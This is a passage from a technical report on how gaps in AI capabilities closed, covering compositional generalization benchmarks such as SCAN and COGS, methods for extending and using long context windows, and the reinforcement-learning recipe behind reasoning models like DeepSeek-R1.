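The theorems were correct, and the gap closed because people began using models in ways that didn't meet their assumptions. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that a model that reads its own earlier output would fall outside their formal setup. The scratchpad paper, published seven months earlier, had models do this. Delétang and colleagues' suggestion about scaling was reasonable for scale alone, but a different kind of remedy was already public, as with multiplication.

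A forecaster needs to check what a proof assumes and how hard each assumption would be to drop. The restriction to non-negative factors came from the standard formulas designers used to compute them, and removing it from Mamba and DeltaNet took about one line of code. Some related models, including Mamba-2, are harder to change because their training code multiplies factors by adding logarithms, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. A transformer's fixed number of layers is harder to give up because it is part of what makes the model fast to train. Having a model write out its steps avoids the limit but makes every answer slower.

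A theorem can also be an early sign that a gap is about to close. Sarrof and colleagues' proof located the cause of the failure precisely enough to suggest the remedy, and a working model followed within six months. An observer would have learned much less from a benchmark score of 50 percent. But developers have less reason to adopt the remedy quickly, because the 1.3-billion-parameter run showed no overall gain on standard benchmarks, and models that write out their steps can solve parity without it.

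## Compositionality: recombining known parts in new ways

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even on hearing it for the first time. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this observation to argue against connectionism, the view that networks of simple units are good models of the mind. They called the link between the two abilities systematicity. According to the summary of their argument in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), the link exists because understanding either sentence means combining the same parts by the same rules.

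A mind that combines symbols by rules would get both abilities together. A network can also have both if someone trains it on both, but it is just as easy to imagine a network that has learned only the first. The theory that minds are networks therefore gives no reason to expect systematic thought.

This claim is about what explains an ability, and no test score can settle it. But it suggests an experiment in which researchers teach a network the parts and the rules, hold back some of the combinations, and test the network on those. The skill of recombining known parts is more broadly called compositionality.

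### A small language of commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, ran this experiment with SCAN, a set of about 21,000 commands in a tiny version of English. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions, for example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Here "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting, and "thrice" means doing something three times. The language has 13 words and 6 actions. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest. They divided the commands in several ways, called splits.

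With a random split of the commands into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. Training on only 4 percent of the commands still gave about 93 percent accuracy. The test commands were not in the training data, so the networks were recombining known parts successfully, at least when the new combinations resembled the old ones.

In the "jump" split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with every combination of the other verbs, such as "run twice" and "walk opposite left". The best network got 1.2 percent right when tested on combinations like "jump twice". When Lake and Baroni held back the combinations of "turn left" instead, the best score was 90.3 percent. In that training data, the action LTURN still appeared alongside other actions in the answers to many other commands, whereas JUMP had appeared only by itself.

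The network's internal states support this explanation. On a scale where 1 means that two states point in the same direction, "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to "look", but "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15 to its nearest neighbour. The network apparently did not represent "jump" as the same kind of word as "run". Because a single bare example might be unfairly little evidence, Lake and Baroni added some combinations with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy rose to 38.3 percent with 8 combinations and to 88.4 percent with 32.

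Even the successes were inconsistent, as one network correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". A third train-test split had longer action sequences in the test set than in the training set. The best network scored 20.8 percent on it, an example of the length-generalization gap.

Researchers disputed from the start whether SCAN measures what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that a network can do well on it without generalizing strongly. Kim and Linzen worried instead that SCAN covers too little of English, so they built COGS to cover more. The task is to turn sentences into logical formulas. A word like "hedgehog" might appear in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and then in the test as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The test includes 21 such kinds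 of new combination. Transformers and LSTMs scored 96 to 99 percent on familiar kinds of sentence but 16 to 35 percent on the new combinations.

### Better training recipes

Much of the transformer's failure on COGS came from stopping training too early. Kim and Linzen followed the standard practice of ending each run once the error on familiar sentences stopped improving. But networks learn the familiar sentences early, and their accuracy on new combinations keeps rising long afterwards. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) turned off early stopping in the original code, and accuracy on new combinations rose from 35 to 65 percent.

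They reached 81 percent with a few more adjustments, including a fixed learning rate and a change in the size of the position signal relative to the numbers that stand for each word. On COGS, the model scored 80 percent with their scaling, 78 percent with the usual scaling and 62 percent with none. All three versions scored 100 percent on familiar sentences, so an ordinary test would not have shown the difference.

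On SCAN, Csordás and colleagues replaced absolute positions with relative ones, which encode how far apart two words are. This mostly stopped the networks from ending their answers too early. A transformer that also reused the same weights in every layer got every longer command right when training covered sequences of up to 26 actions, but only 20 percent with the original limit of 22, which removes some combinations from training altogether. On the hardest splits of CFQ, a benchmark of questions to turn into database queries, the changes raised average accuracy only from 19 to 20 percent. These splits keep the individual parts about equally common in training and test but make the combinations as different as possible.

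Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, took their ideas from convolutional networks, which had done better on the "jump" split. They added to the transformer a gate, which is a learned number in each layer that scales the output of attention, and a learned preference for some distances between words over others. Together, the two changes raised accuracy on that split from 3.4 to 43.0 percent.

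They then tested whether the change helped with other tasks. It didn't help with German-to-English translation, where training data are plentiful, but it did help with Nepali and Sinhala, for which there are few translated texts, and with French phrases whose noun and adjective had never appeared together in training. This makes sense if a network with enough data sees most combinations anyway. These results also mean that developers of large models had little reason to adopt the change.

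### Solutions with the rules built in

Other researchers solved SCAN by designing networks around its structure. One such system, LANE, has a part that recognizes patterns such as "x twice" and another that applies them. Both parts make definite choices, like a conventional program. Csordás and colleagues note that designs with such symbolic components reached 100 percent on SCAN but brought only limited gains on other datasets. These designs work well for a set of commands with a few fixed rules, but ordinary language has far more rules and exceptions than anyone has written down. Developers of the leading language models did not adopt these designs.

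A designer can also put the structure into the training data. In *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, Jiang and Bansal (2021) trained a transformer to produce two counters along with its actions. For "walk left thrice", which takes six actions, the first counter runs 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and gives the number of repetitions still to come. The second runs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and gives the number of actions left in the current repetition. On three splits built the same way as CFQ's hardest ones, accuracy rose from under 8 percent to 100 percent. Someone who already knew the rule had to supply the counters, as with the running totals that helped a network learn multiplication.

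### Pretraining on other text

The networks described so far learned only from the benchmark's own examples. A person who sees "jump" for the first time in SCAN already knows a language, so a network already trained on language might be a fairer comparison.

*Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) compared versions of Google's T5 transformer with and without pre-training on web text. The table gives the average score over seven SCAN splits and the score on new combinations in COGS.

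| Model | SCAN | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters, no pre-training | 43.3 | 32.3 |
| 220 million parameters, pre-trained | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| 3 billion parameters, no pre-training | 3.3 | 15.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, pre-trained | 76.3 | 84.1 |

Without pre-training, the larger network was much worse, probably because it overfitted the small datasets. Increasing the network's size widened the gap on its own but narrowed it when combined with pre-training on a great deal of other text.

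Networks seem to gain something more general from pre-training on languages than the knowledge that "jump" and "walk" are similar English verbs, though Orhan's experiments don't identify what it is. A model pre-trained only to translate German into French scored 62.7 percent on the "jump" split, compared with 2.9 percent for a copy without pre-training. Pre-training mostly on computer code also helped, but pre-training on protein sequences mostly made performance worse.

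Of the 21 kinds of new combination in COGS, 18 put a known word in a new role, and the other 3 involve new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. A network that mastered all of the first kind and none of the second would score 18/21, or 85.7 percent. The scores in the high 70s to mid 80s fall just below that level, as one would expect from networks that had learned to put known words in new roles but not to build new structures.

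### Breaking the command into pieces

A prompt then solved SCAN with no training at all. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had built for writing code. Their method has two stages. The model first splits a command into smaller ones, following eight examples in the prompt. It then translates the pieces in order, and each answer joins the prompt for the next piece. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the pieces for "look around right thrice and walk twice":

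- look right
- look around right
- look around right thrice
- walk twice

This method got 99.7 percent of commands right on the split with longer sequences. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same 14 translation examples but no splitting stage got 16.2 percent. In 2022 the model could evidently carry out each step, but it lacked a procedure for putting the steps in order.

The person who wrote the prompt supplied that procedure. The 14 examples covered the meaning of every SCAN command, so the method did not test whether the model could work out how to use a new word from a single example. The model also wrote its answers in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which an ordinary program then expanded. Its 13 mistakes were in combining pieces. In one, it had to repeat something 12 times (three sets of four) but wrote only 9 repetitions. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of the debate,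 takes results like this as evidence that compositional behaviour can emerge, at least in some cases, in large models trained to predict text.

### Practice on many small languages

Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) published their own remedy in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They kept a standard transformer, with only 1.4 million parameters, and changed its training. Each training episode used a new miniature language with randomly generated rules, and the network had to interpret new phrases after seeing a few examples. Because the meanings changed every time, memorizing them was useless, and the network had to learn how to pick up meanings and combine them. In this report's terms, this is closest to a new training stage.

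Twenty-five people did the same kind of task. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and "fep" meant repeating the previous word's circle three times, so "dax fep" was three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what came before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, then red. People gave exactly the answer the rules require 80.7 percent of the time. The network did so 82.4 percent of the time, and it made some of the same mistakes, such as treating "fep" as the name of a colour.

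The resemblance is less surprising than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training data at about the rate people made them. The benchmark results are better evidence because they involved no human errors. On SCAN's "jump" split, the error rate fell from 99.27 percent with ordinary training to 0.22 percent. The next table compares this result with the other remedies, showing the percentage of commands handled correctly with each.

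| Remedy | "Jump" split | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent networks, 2017 | 1.2 | 20.8 |
| Gate and distance preference (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 43.0 | about 10 |
| Pre-training, 3 billion parameters (Orhan) | 96.1 | 8.3 |
| Practice on many languages (Lake and Baroni, 2023) | 99.8 | 0 |
| Least-to-most prompting (Zhou and colleagues) | at least 99 | 99.7 |

Three different changes solved the "jump" split. Of the methods in the table, only the prompt with instructions for dividing up the task worked on the longer sequences. Some splits were therefore solved years before others, and a forecaster would have needed to ask which split a claim that "SCAN is solved" referred to.

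### Who is wearing the lipstick?

Image generators had a similar weakness. In 2022 they could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut wore the lipstick. The generators drew the right parts but combined them incorrectly, much like a system that can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

The blogger Scott Alexander thought better models would soon fix this. A reader, Vitor, replied that the failure reflected something fundamental that such systems lacked, and that truly solving it might take human-level intelligence. They bet $100, and Alexander sets out the terms in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. He would win if, by June 2025, a model given ten attempts at each of five prompts got every detail right at least once on three of them. The prompts included the fox, a raven with a key in its mouth,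 and a llama with a bell on its tail. Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose staff judged two of the rounds, described Alexander's side as a bet on "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models".

| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
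| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the bet's referee agreeing |

Alexander had claimed victory in September 2022, but he counted three successes and Surge AI's staff counted only one. Prediction markets later put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, which was also too optimistic.

The winning model had a different design from its predecessors. DALL-E was a diffusion model, which gradually turns a whole picture of random noise into an image. GPT-4o's image generator is autoregressive, meaning it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. OpenAI (2025) called this a "fundamental difference". *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model could handle 10 to 20 objects, where other systems struggled with 5 to 8, and that it linked objects more tightly to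 their traits. According to The Verge, Gabriel Goh of OpenAI speculated that the new design might be the reason.

Two facts count against crediting GPT-4o's win to a new architecture. First, Imagen 3 is a diffusion model, and by Alexander's count it had already reached the required three in December 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted four. Neither count had an independent judge, and earlier self-scoring had been generous. Second, heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* notes that Google had built an autoregressive image model, Parti, in 2022, with similar abilities at lower quality, so the design had been available for three years when GPT-4o won.

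Improvements to the old kind of model were therefore probably enough to win the bet. The new design may have helped with the last two prompts, but it is unclear how much, because OpenAI also credits training on text and images together and heavy training afterwards. Alexander was right about the outcome, but he had expected the problem to go away within "a few months of future research", and it took about two and a half years.

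### What exactly closed?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but denied that the problem was solved. His *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* argues that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that success on them is weak evidence about other prompts. Marcus asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed in all four attempts. Alexander had himself reported that GPT-4o failed on a longer prompt, and compared this to a person trying to remember a complicated request after hearing it once.

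Critics say that researchers solved SCAN and COGS without solving systematicity. The usual defence is that people aren't fully systematic either, and Lake and Baroni's experiment supports it, since their participants broke the rules in about one answer in five. But the pattern of errors matters as much as the number. When the answers were longer than any they had studied, the participants got 72.5 percent right and the network trained on many languages got 77.8 percent. Yet the same network failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's new structures. It could fail entirely on unfamiliar forms, where people get only somewhat worse. Lake and Baroni accept that their method doesn't carry over to kinds of generalization the network hasn't been trained on.

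Researchers disagree partly because they use "compositionality" to mean different things. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) separates five skills that had gone by that name, including recombining known parts, handling longer inputs, and coping when a synonym replaces a word. A network can have one of these skills without another, as the results on SCAN show.

The 2023 result meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge by showing that an ordinary network can acquire systematic behaviour. But they were right that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it. The behaviour came from the training, and the same transformer trained in the usual way did not have it. More benchmark results for networks won't settle whether people get their own systematicity from practice or from the structure of the brain.

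### Current models

Marcus's favourite test for image generators was a horse riding an astronaut, the reverse of what the training pictures would suggest. He reports in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 failed it four times out of four in June 2025. Ten months later, Willison published a picture from OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The picture shows three unlikely relations in the right order, though one picture proves little about reliability.

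OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode in which the model reasons before it draws. Alexander predicted in 2025 that planning a picture and checking it against the prompt would help with the harder cases. If the new mode is responsible for the model's success on those cases, the fix resembles the one that worked on SCAN, where the model handled the parts in order instead of producing everything at once.

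SCAN is no longer a good test for language models, because its commands and answers have been public since 2017. Lake and Baroni's preliminary experiments in 2023 suggested that new miniature languages were still difficult for GPT-4, but that model is now several generations old. The exact 20-digit products of October 2026 are more recent evidence. Getting each one right requires applying familiar rules to a combination of digits that almost certainly isn't in the training data. But every model was trained on many explanations of the rules of multiplication, so the products don't show how well current models can use a word they have encountered only once. Marcus predicts that clear failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

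## Long context: accepting a million tokens and using them

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. In 2020, GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can take in a million, enough for several long novels.

Long context involves two gaps, accepting long text and using it well, because a model can accept a long document and still miss a relevant sentence in it. Small changes largely closed the first gap within a few years. The second has narrowed but is still open. Some developers have also changed the architecture, mainly to reduce computing costs.

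### Stretching the positions

Many open models use the rotary position encoding, which divides the d numbers in a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. At position m, pair j turns by the angle

m · θⱼ, where θⱼ = 10000^(−2j/d)

When the network compares a query at position m with a key at position n, the effect of the two rotations depends only on the distance m − n.

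In the smallest model of LLaMA, a family Meta released in 2023, d is 128, so there are 64 pairs. The fastest pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest would need about 54,000. LLaMA's window was 2,048 tokens, so the slowest pair never turned by more than about 14 degrees in training. At position 32,768 it would turn by 217 degrees, far more than it ever did in training.

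*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) showed that attention scores can stay small at every distance used in training and become enormous at longer distances. On texts longer than its context window, LLaMA predicted about as badly as an untrained network.

Their remedy, position interpolation, divides every position by the stretch factor. With an old window of L tokens and a new one of L′, token m gets the position

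m · L / L′

Extending the context from 2,048 tokens to 32,768 means dividing each token's position by 16. Token 32,000 gets position 2,000, and neighbouring tokens are a sixteenth of a position apart. A rotation works just as well with fractional positions, and every angle now lies within the range used in training.

The network still has to adapt to the finer spacing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA for 1,000 steps of 128 texts each, which takes negligible compute compared with pre-training. After only 200 steps, the smallest model could retrieve a five-digit number from anywhere in 32,768 tokens of filler, although at step 600 this range briefly fell to 18,432. Fine-tuning on longer texts without rescaling the positions was far less effective. After 10,000 steps with a target of 8,192 tokens, the usable window had grown only to 2,560.

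The test was lenient, since a distance counted as reached if the model found the number in at least 20 percent of its attempts. On books, the stretched model's predictions kept improving up to 32,768 tokens of context, but on mathematics papers they improved up to 16,384 and then got worse. The stretched model also did worse on short texts. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a paragraph fell from 76.1 to 64.7 percent, though its score on a common-sense test fell by less than 2 points.

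In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) blamed such losses on stretching all pairs equally. The fast pairs help the network tell nearby tokens apart, and slowing them makes this harder. YaRN therefore counts how many full circles each pair makes within the original window. Pairs that make more than 32 keep their speed, pairs that make less than one are slowed by the full stretch factor, and the rest get a mixture of the two. In the LLaMA model above, 17 pairs keep their speed, 23 are slowed fully and 24 get the mixture. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by a constant, about 1.6 for a sixteenfold stretch, which makes attention more selective.

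This took a tenth of the training tokens that earlier methods needed. Llama 2, the next version of Meta's model, had a window of 4,096 tokens. The window grew to about 64,000 tokens after 400 steps of fine-tuning and to 128,000 after another 200, even though no training text was longer than 64,000 tokens.

Both methods are component changes that work on existing models, whereas an encoding such as ALiBi has to be in place before pre-training. A blogger known as kaiokendev published the same interpolation idea just before Chen and colleagues did, and one of YaRN's forerunners first appeared as a Reddit post. The methods spread fast, and by September 2023, about three months later, Meta's Code Llama and Alibaba's Qwen 7B already used variants.

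### Exact attention with less memory

Long texts also need a lot of memory, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. One attention operation produces about 4 million scores for 2,048 tokens and a trillion for a million tokens. At two bytes each, a trillion scores fill 2 terabytes, while a leading chip in 2022 had 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory.

Many researchers tried to approximate attention with fewer calculations, but their methods often ran no faster because the chips spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) kept the attention formula and changed the order of the calculation.

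Softmax seems to need all the scores at once, because each weight is a share of the total. FlashAttention instead works through the text in blocks small enough for the chip's fast memory. For each block it records the highest score, m, and the sum ℓ of e^(s − m) over the block's scores s. Two blocks then combine as

m = max(m₁, m₂)

ℓ = e^(m₁ − m) · ℓ₁ + e^(m₂ − m) · ℓ₂

The same rescaling combines the weighted sums of the values, so the program never has to store the full table of scores. The result is the same as that of ordinary attention, apart from rounding.

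With FlashAttention, the extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text, but the number of calculations still grows with the square of the length. In a test on GPT-2, FlashAttention did about 13 percent more arithmetic than the standard method, but it moved 4.4 gigabytes to and from main memory instead of 40.3 and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. A later survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), describes FlashAttention's speed as competitive with approximate methods.

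FlashAttention is an even smaller change than a component change, because the network computes the same function as before. It still helped close a documented gap. No transformer had beaten chance on Path-X, a benchmark with inputs of about 16,000 tokens, until one trained with FlashAttention scored 61.4 percent. Dao and colleagues attribute this result solely to the longer inputs that FlashAttention made possible.

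### The growth of context windows

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists the context windows of OpenAI's early models, and Willison gives those of Anthropic's Claude models up to 2025. The last entry is from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1,024 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 4,096 |
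| 2023 | GPT-4 | 8,192, later 128,000 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |

Claude 3 could already accept more than a million tokens in March 2024, but Anthropic offered this only to selected customers. Position interpolation, the best-known public method for extending context windows, was published in June 2023. By then, OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 with a window of about 32,000 tokens. Leading developers thus had some way of extending windows before this method was public, so its publication gave outsiders no advance warning.

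Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the longest windows had grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023. At that rate, a window of 32,000 tokens would have grown to more than 800 million by mid-2026, but Anthropic's has stayed at a million since 2025. One likely reason is the time and expense of processing very long inputs, which Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* warns could be prohibitive without better hardware and algorithms.

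### What models do with a full window

Early tests showed that models could accept a long text without using all of it reliably. The 2023 study *Lost in the Middle* found that models had trouble using information in the middle of a long input. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models on tasks whose difficulty it tried to hold constant while varying only the length. Performance declined as inputs grew longer, an effect that became known as context rot.

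The models in those tests are now out of date. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison from 2026, tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The tasks included finding repeated references, combining scattered facts, answering questions and understanding code. Each score in the table is an average over all lengths up to the one shown, with more weight on the longer ones. The maximum score is 100.

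| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Relative loss (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.7 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23.4 |
| GLM-4.7, without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5 |

The average loss over all 26 models was 24.3 percent. That figure mixes the two gaps, because the researchers cut the middle out of any text longer than a model's window. GLM-4.7 has a window of only about 200,000 tokens, so much of its loss comes from text it never received.

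Models with a million-token window also scored lower on longer inputs, but not on every task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for finding repeated references fell from 85 to 50 when the range of input lengths was extended to a million tokens. It still scored 98 at learning to classify items from labelled examples in the prompt, so success on one long-context task is poor evidence of success on another.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested models on answering questions about a set of documents, a common business use. A program generated the documents from a database, so every correct answer was known and no model could have seen the questions in training. Among 26 open-weight models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the median loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. One very weak model improved slightly, and the others lost between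 3.2 and 28.3 points.

Some models' accuracy dropped suddenly as the context grew. GLM 4.6 answered 86 percent of questions correctly at 128,000 tokens but only 38 percent at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it also invented answers to 72 percent of the questions about people or details that weren't in the documents. Even the best of the 11 models tested at that length did so about 10 percent of the time.

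Epoch AI reported that the input length at which the top models were 80 percent accurate on two benchmarks had risen more than 250-fold in nine months. The models in both 2026 comparisons now have successors, so the scores above probably understate what the best current models can do.

### Length or competition?

A longer set of documents contains more names, dates and figures that resemble the right answer, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length itself or from these similar details. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) separated the two. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random words, or more sentences about secret codes.

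With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96 percent of the time. When sentences about other codes replaced the filler, its accuracy was between 11 and 21 percent at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The softmax formula suggests why. Suppose the right sentence scores 14 points higher than the filler. Each filler token then gets about 1.2 million (e^14) times less weight, so 32,000 filler tokens together take less than 3 percent of the attention. But a single competing sentence with the same score as the right one takes about half. In trials with five small models, the share of attention on the right sentence explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how much performance dropped, while text length explained 2 to 8 percent.

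The result is strong evidence that length alone does little harm to simple retrieval, at least in small models and up to 32,000 tokens. It is weaker evidence about competition in ordinary documents. Most of the damage came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and a text of 32,000 tokens contained about 50 of them. Nothing in the text marks one code as correct, so a person would also have to guess. Sentences about the codes of other things, which are closer to what a real document would contain, did far less harm in texts of up to 2,000 tokens.

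Du and colleagues had earlier suggested that length itself lowers accuracy. They hid the filler from the model's attention but kept the positions it would have occupied, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced the drop but found that, in the retrieval task, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible didn't lower it at all. Hiding text creates a long gap between positions, and such gaps don't occur in the network's training, so it isn't a fair test of length. Length may still hurt reasoning, since padding general-knowledge questions with 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered one model's accuracy from 59 to 36 percent.

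If the contents of the window matter more than its size, changing how the window is used should help. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied open models that search the web over many steps. As failed searches accumulated in the window, the models often gave up or settled for an answer they marked as uncertain, long before the window was full. Prompting them to keep going made almost no difference.

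Removing old material worked much better. Qwen3.5-397B's average accuracy on three search benchmarks rose from 54.4 to 64.9 percent when it handed parts of the job to copies of itself, which returned only short summaries. GLM-4.7 improved from 51.8 to 60.4 percent when it summarized its progress whenever the text reached a set length. Part of the gain came from more searching, since both methods more than doubled the number of searches and page visits on the hardest benchmark.

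### Changing the architecture to save money

With FlashAttention, the number of calculations still grows with the square of the text's length. A model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens while it generates text. To reduce this computation and memory use, developers changed attention itself in two main ways.

Sparse attention gives each query only a selected part of the text. *MSA*, from a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), stores each document as a series of chunks and averages the keys and values within each chunk. A small added component compares the question with the chunks, picks the documents with the best matches and passes only those to attention. Position numbers restart at zero in every document, so a larger collection never produces numbers unfamiliar to the model.

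After training on texts of 64,000 tokens, the system answered questions over collections of up to 100 million tokens, and its score fell by less than 9 percent between 16,000 and 100 million. The method is more like a search engine inside the network than like reading. It suits questions that can be answered from a few documents, but it would probably do worse on a question that depends on every document, such as how many of them mention a certain city.

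Hybrids replace most attention layers with linear recurrent ones, like the DeltaNet layers that can track parity. The computation in a recurrent layer grows only in proportion to the length, but its fixed-size state can't keep every detail, so designers keep some full attention. Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Mohsenvand used for exact arithmetic, has 18 recurrent layers and 6 with full attention. This cuts the computation that grows with the square of the length to about a quarter of what 24 attention layers would need, but doesn't eliminate it.

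Hybrids don't show a consistent advantage in using long texts. In Roig's test, the hybrid Qwen3 Next lost 11.2 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the least of the 11 models, but Qwen3 30B, which uses ordinary attention, lost only 12.5. In *ATLAS*, Qwen3 Next lost about 35 percent of its score between the two ranges, while the larger Qwen3 235B, which uses ordinary attention, lost 25 percent. Another hybrid, Kimi-Linear, lost 22 percent, against 29 percent for the ordinary Kimi K2. These comparisons are rough because the models also differ in size, training and window length, but a large benefit would probably still show.

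The hybrids therefore made an existing remedy more efficient but did not close either gap. Open models with ordinary attention had already reached 128,000 tokens in 2023 through rescaled positions and a little fine-tuning. What made million-token windows possible is less certain, because the companies that sell the leading models do not publish their full designs. Some prices still reflect the expense of processing long inputs. In March 2026, Willison reported that Anthropic had begun charging its standard rate across the full million tokens on two models, while Google charged more for prompts above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI for those above 272,000.

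## Multi-step reasoning: a new training stage on an old architecture

In early 2024, two years after chain-of-thought prompting appeared, the leading models still failed at many problems that take more than a few steps. They were unreliable at planning puzzles, in which one illegal move ruins the plan, and weak at competition mathematics. They solved almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a set that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ between puzzles, so memorized answers are little help.

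Scaling up models had hardly narrowed this gap. According to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024. Years earlier, simple programs that tried one rule after another had scored up to 50 percent. In December 2024 a new OpenAI model, o3, scored 75.7 percent.

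### Learning from marked answers

OpenAI had introduced the method three months before with o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, but it kept the details to itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a full recipe, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had been through pre-training only. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Each step of the training went like this:

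1. Take 32 problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a definite result or programming tasks with test cases.
2. Have the model write 16 attempts at each problem. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. Score each attempt by its final answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Nobody marks the reasoning in between. (A second reward, left out here, is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.)
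4. Compare each score r with the other scores for the same problem: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Adjust the weights so that attempts with a positive A become more probable and the others less so, with limits on how far the model can move in one step.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the method can only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

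After 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million attempts, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking a vote among several answers to each problem raised it to 86.7 percent. The model had also begun to write much longer responses, often thousands of tokens, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Late in the run, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

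The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples and then alternated between reinforcement learning and more fine-tuning. The readable examples cut the AIME score to 59.0 percent, and the later stages raised it to 79.8 percent.

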